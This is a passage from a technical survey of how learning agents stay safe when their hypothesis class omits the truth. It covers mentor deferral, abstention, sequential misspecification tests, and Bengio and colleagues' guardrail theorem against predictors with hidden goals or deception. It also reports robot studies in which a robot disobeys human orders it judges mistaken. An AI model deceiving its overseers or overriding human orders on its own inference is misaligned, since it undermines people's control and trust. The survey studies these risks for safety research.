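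For example, suppose an agent guesses coin tosses and earns 1 for each correct guess. Every even-numbered toss lands heads, but the odd-numbered tosses come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. Any ordinary hypothesis the agent can store may be wrong about the odd tosses, but a partial hypothesis can require heads on even tosses and allow anything on odd ones. An agent that guesses heads on even tosses and at random on odd ones earns 0.75 per toss on average, however the odd tosses land.

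Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with partial hypotheses. The true environment must still satisfy one of the agent's hypotheses, but an agent too small to store a complete model of its world may well be able to store a true description of part of it.

Infra-Bayesianism also adds an offset term to each element of a credal set, alongside the probabilistic part, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. The offset matters when the agent learns something new.

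Suppose exactly one of two boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent's hypothesis doesn't specify which. If a fair coin lands tails, the agent gets box 2. If it lands heads, the agent can choose between box 1 and a payment of 0.4. Before the toss, a plan to choose box 1 has an expected value of 0.5 wherever the prize is. A plan to take the payment has an expected value of only 0.2 if box 2 is empty, so the agent plans to choose box 1.

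Now the coin lands heads. If the agent recalculates the worst case using only what can still happen, it takes the payment and abandons its plan, because box 1 may be empty. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by including what the agent would have earned on tails. If the prize is in box 2, those earnings contribute an offset of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Choosing box 1 is then still worth 0.5 whichever box holds the prize, so the agent keeps to its plan.

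### What the regret bounds compare

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a regret bound for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, where each hypothesis gives a credal set for each option. Let V be the highest lower expectation that any option has under the true hypothesis. Over N steps,

N × V − (expected total reward)

grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the shape of the hypothesis class.

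In the coin example, V is 0.75 per toss. If the odd tosses always landed tails, an agent that noticed could earn 1 per toss, but a bound of this kind would still guarantee only about 0.75. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* describes this standard as easier to meet than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight.

A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is certainly true, but its V is the lowest possible reward, so the guarantee is useless. Designers therefore need hypotheses that are weak enough to be true but still rule out enough outcomes to give a useful guarantee.

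The 2024 bound holds only on average and for a number of steps known in advance. Kosoy also left open when an algorithm with low regret can run efficiently. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers environments in which actions change the state. In one of its classes, each hypothesis has one recommended action in each state and does not constrain the results of other actions. Even for the recommended action, it requires only that the expected sum of the reward and some function of the next state be at least a given constant. Such a hypothesis can be true even if it omits nearly everything about the environment.

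Partial hypotheses could also help in the workshop example, where the machine starts a fire on its 50th use. Suppose one true hypothesis correctly predicts handwork and the first 49 uses of the machine, and allows any rewards between 0 and 1 afterward. The agent gives this hypothesis weight w and the false good-machine model weight 1 − w, then averages their lower expectations. In the long run, continuing to use the machine is worth 0.8(1 − w) per step, and stopping after 49 uses is worth 0.6. The agent stops in time only if w is above 0.25. The first 49 uses cannot raise w, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

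The regret bounds do not solve this problem. Kosoy's bandit algorithm adapts a standard method that tries whichever option could still turn out best. That is reasonable when choices have no lasting effects, but in the workshop the algorithm would act on the good-machine model and start the fire. Partial hypotheses make realizability easier to satisfy, but an agent that can fall into traps still needs a mentor or enough weight on cautious hypotheses.

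### A mentor and a measure of similarity

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies an agent with no model of its environment. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who follows a fixed policy. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The aim is that, as the number of steps T grows, the agent's regret and the fraction of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

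The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn about danger only from the mentor's choices. To apply those choices to new inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let s(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe on input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

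Under this assumption, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would require a representation that places the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the representation, but it must be able to measure how far an input is from the nearest relevant input it has asked about.

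In the workshop, local generalization can hold if the input includes the number of times the machine has run. The mentor uses the machine after 48 uses and refuses after 49. If the agent treats the two counts as different enough, it asks the mentor and copies the refusal. If the input includes only the temperature and the time of day, the assumption fails, because using the machine can be safe one day and disastrous the next on identical input. Designers therefore have to include whatever matters for safety in the input, though they no longer have to put the true environment in a prior.

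### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing fraction of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof in *Avoiding Catastrophe* divides the possible inputs into many sections, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another.

For example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin toss decided in advance which one. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It takes the risky action on about 45% of steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is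 about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is always safe.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy can follow any of 2^10,000 patterns. The positive result therefore assumes that the policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, by one of two measures:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner. The opponent picks the inputs one at a time, and some policy in the class must fit all the answers.

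Policies that take one action below a threshold and another above it have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives the "above" action on the lower of two inputs and the "below" action on the higher one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the opponent can always pick an input in the middle of the interval where the threshold might lie and declare the learner's guess wrong.

This strategy is impossible if the inputs are smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. Inputs then rarely land in the small interval that is still uncertain.

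The agent's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero if local generalization holds and the mentor's class has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. For a class of VC dimension d and inputs with n dimensions, the regret is at most of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T.

The agent runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the policy class, and it asks the mentor at random times to find out which policies are wrong. Before it takes the action that Hedge proposes, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action on a sufficiently similar input, and if not, it asks the mentor. Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the loss from each one small, because the mentor took the same action on a similar input.

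### The mentor must still be in a known class

This result still assumes realizability for the mentor, because the agent must know a policy class that contains the mentor's exact policy. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption realizability in their later paper. They explain that the usual bounds without it grow roughly as √T, which is too weak for their main theorem.

But the assumption is easier to satisfy here than for Cohen and colleagues' imitator, because the class can be uncountable, like the class of all thresholds. The bound depends on the dimension of the class, whereas the imitator's guarantee weakens as the prior weight of the mentor's policy shrinks.

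The agent also fails more gradually if the assumption is false. The similarity check does not use the class, so any single action is still at most slightly riskier than the mentor's. However, the mistakes may never become rare. Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, L is 1, and the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor 1% of the time. Over a million steps, the later paper's algorithm treats inputs as similar if they are within 0.01 of each other. Ten thousand mistakes, each adding a risk of up to 0.01, give a bound of 100, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To reduce the total to 0.01, the agent would have to lower the similarity distance to 10^-6. Covering a unit square at that distance takes about 10^12 questions, far more than the number of steps.

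### Matching the mentor when actions are irreversible

The *Avoiding Catastrophe* paper compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs the agent encounters. Plaut and colleagues' later paper compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps doing worse than the mentor. The environment is a Markov decision process that never resets and can have infinitely many states. Local generalization now applies to the effects of actions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next states differ only slightly from those under the mentor's action for the current state.

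Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm works here. Roughly, each action has a small chance of taking the agent off the path the mentor would have followed. If these chances add up to R over a run of T steps, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. The agent therefore loses at most about R in expected reward per step, or about T × R in total. Since R approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step. The algorithm doesn't use rewards, so its earlier bound applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including the one this argument needs.

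Plaut and colleagues think this may be the first proof that an agent can earn about as much reward as its mentor, and gradually stop needing help, in an unfamiliar environment of unlimited size where mistakes can be permanent. Kosoy's delegating agent can do better than its mentor, but only in an environment with finitely many states.

The bound on the average loss per step is of order

L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ).

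If L and d are 1 and we leave out the constant and the smoothness term, this falls below 1 after about 5,500 steps for one-dimensional inputs and about 10^44 steps for ten-dimensional inputs. The rate is slow because covering a space with many dimensions takes many questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations could improve it a lot. They also acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

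### Abstaining without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (October 2025), Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while committing gives a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at a known, familiar input. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

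The algorithm abstains on any input farther than about ln T from the familiar point. It divides the region inside that distance into small cubes and commits in each one until the rewards show that doing so is harmful. It therefore learns partly from mistakes, each of which can cause a loss of up to roughly L ln T. Designers can use it only if losses of that size are acceptable.

No class of hypotheses or policies has to contain the truth, but the agent must know L and the amount of noise in the rewards. Abstaining must also be safe, which it is not for a car in the middle of a highway, and some inputs must be familiar enough to explore. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero. Committing might always give a reward of 1, or it might give 1 − LT, and the agent cannot find out which without risking a catastrophe.

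The regret over T steps is at most of order

(L + v) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where v measures the variance of the noise and the last factor is the probability that an input is at least ln T from the familiar point. The bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n. For n = 2, with the constants set to 1, the first term is larger than T until T reaches about 10^20. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so until then the bound does not show that the algorithm is better than doing nothing.

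### Judging danger by the ideal posterior

Bengio and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to hypothesis classes that don't contain the truth. They train a predictor to approximate the ideal Bayesian posterior, the distribution that exact Bayesian inference would produce from a given prior and dataset. In their safety theorem, they assess danger using this posterior's probabilities, not real-world probabilities.

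Designers first specify a harmful event. A guardrail withholds a prediction if, by the predictor's own estimate, releasing it rather than withholding it would raise the log-odds of that event by at least a set amount. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the ideal posterior, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a separate limit for the whole deployment.

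The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors into narrow bands by training loss and define R as the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over the bands, which is the overall probability of a dangerous predictor. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a million. Whether the result is reassuring depends on the evidence that C and R are small.

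Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, serious harm occurs only if a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. In a neural network, the errors could well be far from independent, because a single mistake about what harms people could cause all of them.

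The argument that C is small requires that training never reward a predictor for the consequences of releasing its predictions. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls this property consequence invariance in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper. Without such a reward, training does not directly favor dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by accident, if they share some feature that lowers the training loss. The theorem assumes that any such effect is limited.

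Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. R is especially hard to estimate at low losses, because a randomly initialized network almost never predicts well. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The approach gives a safety bound that does not depend on whether the hypothesis class contains the true world. It addresses the worry that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals, and it turns generalization to deployment into a question of how closely the predictor matches the ideal posterior.

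Without realizability, there is no assurance that the posterior reflects real hazards. If the workshop agent has only its two false models, for example, the posterior gives a fire zero probability, so no predictor counts as dangerous. R and the theorem's bound are then both zero.

A safe deployment also requires the ideal posterior itself to stay within the overall limit when it operates behind the guardrail, with harm still measured by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption, because many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 releases each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%.

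The paper's separate argument that the predictor will be accurate does assume realizability, meaning that at least one causal model in the class is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. As with the universal class of environments, this makes it plausible that the class contains a correct model, but it does not show that a finite dataset is enough to find it.

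LawZero presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. This is plausible for deception, since a deceptive predictor has to depart from the posterior, but a predictor that matches the posterior can still be wrong about the world.

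## Detecting misspecification and deferring because of it

A deferring agent usually asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. It could also ask when all of them fit its data badly, which would let it detect some failures of realizability. Statisticians have developed tests for poor fit, and some remain valid when the agent runs them at every step. These tests work well for errors that recur in the data, but they cannot detect a danger the agent has not yet encountered.

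### Why the posterior cannot show that every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. If every hypothesis had given the data a probability a billion times smaller, normalizing the weights would cancel that factor and leave the posterior unchanged. Disagreement between plausible hypotheses depends only on their predictions and posterior weights, so it does not reflect the lower probabilities either.

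The agent in the earlier coin example has two models of a fair coin, which give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.95. After 50 heads in 100 flips, it is almost certain of the 0.9 model, so no real disagreement remains. But under that model, the probability of 50 or fewer heads is about 6×10^-24. An agent that calculated this probability would have good reason to reject the 0.9 model, and the 0.95 model fits even worse.

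The marginal likelihood, the total that Bayes' rule divides by, measures how well the whole model class fits the data, but it is hard to interpret alone. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips is extremely improbable, even under the true model. A test for misspecification therefore needs a benchmark, either the data that the class would typically produce or the predictions of a rival model outside the class.

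### Comparing the data with typical data

In a posterior predictive check, the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates a dataset from that hypothesis, and calculates a statistic of the dataset. If the same statistic for the real data is far outside the simulated range, the hypothesis class probably does not contain the truth.

Whether an agent detects misspecification depends on which statistic it checks. Suppose its class contains every coin with a constant bias, but the real coin tends to repeat its last result. The agent sees 200 separate pairs of tosses, of which 70 are two heads, 70 are two tails, and 60 are mixed. Half of the tosses are heads, so the agent finds nothing wrong if it checks the number of heads. If it checks the number of matching pairs, it finds 140 where it would expect about 100, a gap of more than five standard deviations.

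*Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) addresses whether any member of a family could have produced the data. One approach, which *Optimal Transport-Based Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2025) uses, is to fit the family to the data and compare the data with an artificial sample from the fitted member. The cutoff for rejection has to account for the same data having determined the fit.

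For counts like those of the coin pairs, *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) gives a formula based on KL divergence. Let D be the divergence of the best-fitting member from the observed frequencies. If the class contains the truth, 2nD approximately follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. In the example, D is 0.082 and n is 200, so 2nD is about 33. This exceeds 6, the cutoff for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the test rejects every coin with a constant bias.

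Another check compares the agent's actual log loss with the loss expected if its model is true. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.4, the expected loss is 0.673 per flip, but on a fair coin the actual loss averages 0.714. After 1,000 flips, the total loss typically exceeds the expected total by more than six standard deviations.

This check is simple, but it can miss severe misspecification. If an agent predicts 0.5 for a coin that always lands heads, its loss on every toss is exactly ln 2, which is the loss it expected.

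These tests also assume that the agent checks the data once, at a time fixed in advance. Checking a standard 5% test at ten evenly spaced points raises the probability of a false alarm to about 19%, and an agent that keeps checking forever is certain to raise one eventually. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem among scientists. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

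### Betting against the agent's predictions

Ramdas and colleagues describe an approach that avoids this problem by treating a test as a series of bets. A skeptic starts with a stake of 1. Before each observation, the skeptic spends the whole stake on tickets whose expected payoff under the model is no more than their price. The skeptic can never go into debt. If the model is true, no strategy can reliably make money, so a large stake is evidence that the model is false.

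When the tickets are exactly fair, the stake is a martingale under the model, which statisticians call a test martingale. If the model is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ by Ville's inequality, the martingale bound that the safety proofs use. The bound covers all times at once, so the agent can check the stake at every step. The corresponding measure for a single batch of data is an e-value, which is any nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is true.

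Suppose the agent gives the next observation x_t a probability p_t(x_t), while a rival forecast gives it q_t(x_t). The rival has to make its forecast before seeing the observation. A deferral rule is then:

1. Start with K_0 = 1.
2. After each observation, set K_t = K_{t−1} × q_t(x_t)/p_t(x_t).
3. Defer to the mentor from the first time K_t reaches 1/δ until somebody has repaired the hypothesis class.

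For example, suppose the agent predicts heads with probability 0.4, the coin is fair, and the rival forecast is 0.5. Heads multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The logarithm of the stake therefore grows by an average of

½ ln 1.25 + ½ ln 0.833 ≈ 0.0204

per flip, which is the KL divergence of the agent's prediction from the truth. With δ = 0.01, the stake has to reach 100. Since ln 100 ≈ 4.605, this takes about 226 flips. Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 150 flips.

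No other test could do much better. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that, for independent observations, a test with false-alarm probability δ needs at least ln(1/δ)/D observations on average, where D is the KL divergence of the closest model in the class. In the example, this bound is also about 226.

### Testing every hypothesis at once

An agent with many hypotheses could test its posterior-weighted average prediction. But this prediction can be poor at first even if one of the hypotheses is true. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the bound on the false-alarm probability rises from δ to δ/w, and this bound is useless when w is tiny.

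Ramdas and colleagues describe a better method, in which the skeptic plays a separate game against each hypothesis and counts only the smallest stake, which is called an e-process. When the smallest stake reaches 1/δ, the data are strong evidence against every hypothesis in the class. If one of the hypotheses is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ, however small that hypothesis's prior weight.

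Adding such a rule to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would not weaken its safety theorem, because extra deferrals only give the mentor more control. The rule would require extra computation, but if realizability holds, it leaves the agent's behavior unchanged with probability at least 1 − δ.

This test can still trigger too late. For example, the earlier imitator, whose 0.4 and 0.7 models are both wrong about a mentor who goes left half the time, usually stops asking after about 210 demonstrations. By then the smallest stake has typically reached only about 70, and without further demonstrations it cannot reach 100. An agent that relies on this test should therefore keep consulting its mentor occasionally even when its hypotheses agree, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent already does for exploration.

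### Finding a rival forecast

The stake grows only if the rival forecast predicts better than every hypothesis in the class. In the coin example, the rival forecast was exactly right, but designers who knew the truth would have included it in the class.

The skeptic can instead bet on a rival that learns from the data. With Laplace's rule, which estimates the coin's bias from the flips so far, the stake reaches 100 after about 330 flips instead of 226. The skeptic can also divide the initial stake among many rivals. If 1% of the stake is on the right rival, the alarm is delayed to about 450 flips, because that 1% has to grow by a factor of 10,000.

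Each rival predictor can detect only certain kinds of error. Suppose an agent predicts 0.5 for a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Laplace's rule also predicts about 0.5, so a bet on it never makes money. A rival that gives a 90% probability to each toss differing from the last would multiply its starting stake by 100 in about eight tosses.

No computable rival can trigger the alarm for the universal class, which contains every computable environment. The rival is itself one of the hypotheses, so the stake against that hypothesis stays at 1. An agent can detect its own misspecification only if its class omits some computable environment, which is true of any agent that a computer can run.

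Adding any good rival to the class may help, but a rival forecast only has to predict the next observation, while a hypothesis used for planning has to predict the effects of actions. For example, a rule that tracks frequencies can show that the agent's model of a machine is wrong even if the rule cannot replace that model.

### Dangers that have not happened yet

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step, and none of the agent's hypotheses includes it. The probability that it does not occur in the first 1,000 steps is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. In those runs, the agent's predictions may look perfect. A stake that has not grown is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, and it is no evidence about actions nobody has tried.

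In the workshop, likewise, no bet against the good-machine model can make money on average before the machine's 50th use starts the fire.

Even if the agent could survive the hazard, it would usually have to experience it before detecting that its model is wrong. Suppose the hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step, but the agent's model puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000. By Agrawal and colleagues' bound, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 12,700 steps on average to detect the error, and the hazard occurs more than once on average in that time.

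### Choosing a tolerance

With enough data, a sensitive test will reject almost any practical model because, according to *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024), models are wrong in almost all real applications. An agent that predicts 0.499 for a fair coin is accurate enough for nearly any purpose, but the betting rule would still make it defer after about 2.3 million flips. Unless the rule allows for small errors, an agent that runs long enough will end up deferring permanently.

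*On approximate validation of models* (2019) proposes, as earlier statisticians did, testing whether the truth is close to a useful model instead of exactly equal to it. In the coin example, designers might accept any true probability within 0.05 of the agent's prediction of 0.4. The skeptic then has to make money even against a forecast of 0.45, and it takes about 916 flips to detect that the coin is fair.

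A tolerance that is reasonable for ordinary outcomes can be far too high for disasters. With a tolerance of 0.05, a fire could have a 5% chance of happening even though the model rules it out. Designers therefore need to set the tolerance according to how much harm an error could do, which requires some idea of which outcomes are harmful.

An alarm also does not show which of the agent's predictions are still usable. If 60% of the machine's parts were good instead of 75%, the alarm would eventually sound, although the agent's predictions about handwork would still be right. The skeptic could run separate bets on different kinds of prediction. With 100 bets, each stake would have to reach 100/δ before the alarm sounded, to keep the overall false-alarm probability at δ. For δ = 0.01, this again delays the alarm in the coin example from about 226 flips to about 450. The agent would then know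 which kinds of prediction its class gets wrong, but it would still need help with them until somebody improved the class.

### When a human's orders make no sense

A human's behavior may reflect dangers or preferences that the agent has never observed, so the agent can also test whether its hypotheses explain what the human does. Much of this work concerns robots that infer goals from human behavior.

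*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights but sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot's model is right, inferring the weights and acting on its best estimate gets at least as much reward on average as always obeying.

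The simulations had ten actions and ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of the features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the true model and eventually gained the full advantage of acting on its own judgment. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

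They also give the robot a way to detect missing features. Some orders cannot be optimal under any weights. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weights make the middle one best. A robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood will follow any first order that could be optimal. The robot obeys its first ten orders, but also checks whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. If it would have refused too many, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

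However, the test can miss a small gap. With ten random actions and nine known features, each action is always the best under some set of weights. A robot missing one of the ten features would therefore pass the test every time.

### Human input that no goal explains

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a more gradual measure. Its robot assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that better serve their goal. The parameter β sets the strength of this tendency, and at β = 0 the person acts at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it from each piece of human input. If β is low for every goal in the robot's hypothesis class, the person probably wants something outside that class. In effect, the robot compares all its goals with the hypothesis that the person is acting at random.

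When a person physically corrects the robot, it compares their push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from their body and happens to move it closer to the table. A smaller push straight down would have lowered it just as much. If the robot's model includes the table but not the person's body, the robot infers that the push was probably not about the table and learns little from it.

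In a first experiment, 12 people each corrected a robot arm while it carried a cup. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature (p = 0.002). In a second experiment, 12 people corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the model included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. Estimating β significantly reduced the robot's regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when it was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not think the robot understood the task any better. This is unsurprising, since the robot ignored the corrections it could not explain and had still not learned what people wanted.

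Stopping to ask seems safer than ignoring the input. The robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) can do either, depending on the setting. It asks for clarification when the most likely β is below a threshold for every goal.

A similar rule could help in the workshop. Neither of the agent's models fits a sensible mentor who uses the machine 49 times and then repeatedly refuses, because the refusals make no sense if the machine is good and the earlier uses make no sense if it is bad. An agent that noticed this could suspect a hidden danger before the fire. But it would have to ask the mentor at the right time, and the version with β = 0.999 (Cohen and Hutter's pessimism setting, unrelated to the robot's β) has usually stopped asking before the 49th use.

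The 2020 paper also tests full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features covered efficiency and the distances to the table and the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature covered, the robot's confidence was low for every goal.

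Two other cases were less successful. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favored lowering it immediately, so the model seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly even though it included the relevant feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved this second problem.

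Bobu and colleagues expect the first kind of error to become more common as hypothesis classes grow, because a larger class is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits. This is a problem for the advice to include more features, because a richer class is less likely to be misspecified, but any misspecification is harder to notice.

### Asking about features and adding new ones

Recent work has moved from detecting poor explanations to asking better questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. This variation may mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, or that they were too busy with other parts of the task to demonstrate it well. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

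In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such a question improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behavior first did not help significantly. The difference is statistically clear but small. The robot was always told which feature to name, so the study tested the value of the question, not the detection method.

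This method assumes that the robot's list already includes every relevant feature, so it reduces uncertainty among the hypotheses in its class but cannot find a missing one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes the same assumption and uses the detected features to choose which preferences to ask about.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does extend the class. When a person says something such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the robot's current features explain the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new feature and writes code to calculate it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove irrelevant ones. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, the system earned 91% to 100% of the possible reward on a normalized scale, compared with 64% to 99% when the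 language model rewrote the whole feature list in one step.

The system still depends on a person noticing the mistake, so it does not protect against a danger that appears without warning. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which the paper reports works well for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The language model's judgment has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

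Anca Dragan, a coauthor of the Milli et al. and Bobu et al. papers, discusses this change in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Dragan used to worry that a cleaning robot would not know that people value a house of cards. Language models now usually contain this kind of information, so Dragan worries more that the goal they are trained to pursue leaves it out. Dragan thinks asking the model what people want is promising, but a small change in wording can reverse the answer.

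### Neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference

Calculating a posterior can be very slow, so researchers sometimes train a neural network to estimate it, a method called amortized Bayesian inference. They simulate many datasets from a model and train the network to estimate the parameters that generated each one. The network can then estimate a posterior for new data almost immediately.

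Exact Bayesian inference gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if the model is false. But *BayesFlow 2* (2026) warns that when real data look unlike any of the simulations, the network's output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. Safety proofs based on posterior weights would then fail at an earlier step, because the agent would not have the posterior they describe.

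*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) tests for misspecification by comparing the network's compressed summaries of real and simulated datasets. If the real and simulated summaries are far apart, the simulations probably miss something important.

Summaries of the data can reveal misspecification only if they keep enough information. In one experiment, the task was to estimate two averages, which requires only two summary numbers. A network with just two summaries could not detect that the model's noise was wrong, but a network with extra summaries could. An agent that keeps only the information it needs for its task may therefore discard the evidence that its model is wrong.

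According to *BayesFlow 2*, researchers now widely regard detecting and reducing misspecification as part of the standard workflow for these networks, but how to reduce its effects is still an open problem. Sometimes the simplest remedy is to include outliers in the simulations, which makes the network much more robust to them but loses some accuracy. The designers have to guess what kind of surprise to include, as they do when adding a breakdown to the workshop agent's class.

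## Whether overparameterized neural networks are approximately realizable

Large neural networks might seem to make misspecification a minor problem. Many are overparameterized, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than training examples, and they can represent an enormous range of functions. Perhaps some setting of the weights is always close enough to the truth for the safety proofs to apply, at least approximately. For that, four things have to hold:

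- Some setting of the weights represents the truth closely.
- The prior that the network implies gives such settings a useful amount of weight.
- Training finds one of them, or samples fairly from the posterior.
- The result is right in the unfamiliar situations where an agent would need to defer.

The evidence gets weaker from the top of this list to the bottom.

### What universal approximation guarantees

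According to a typical universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some large enough network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. The size needed depends on the function, and the theorem does not cover inputs outside the region.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) criticizes as misleading the common explanation that networks work so well because of these theorems, since even histograms have the same property. For example, a histogram with 100 equal bins can approximate any function on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.005 if the function's slope stays between -1 and 1. But if a bin contains no data, nothing determines the histogram's value there.

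A small tolerance does not even ensure a small KL divergence. If a network's probabilities are all within 0.001 of the true ones, it may still give probability 0 to a disaster whose true probability is 0.001, which makes the divergence infinite.

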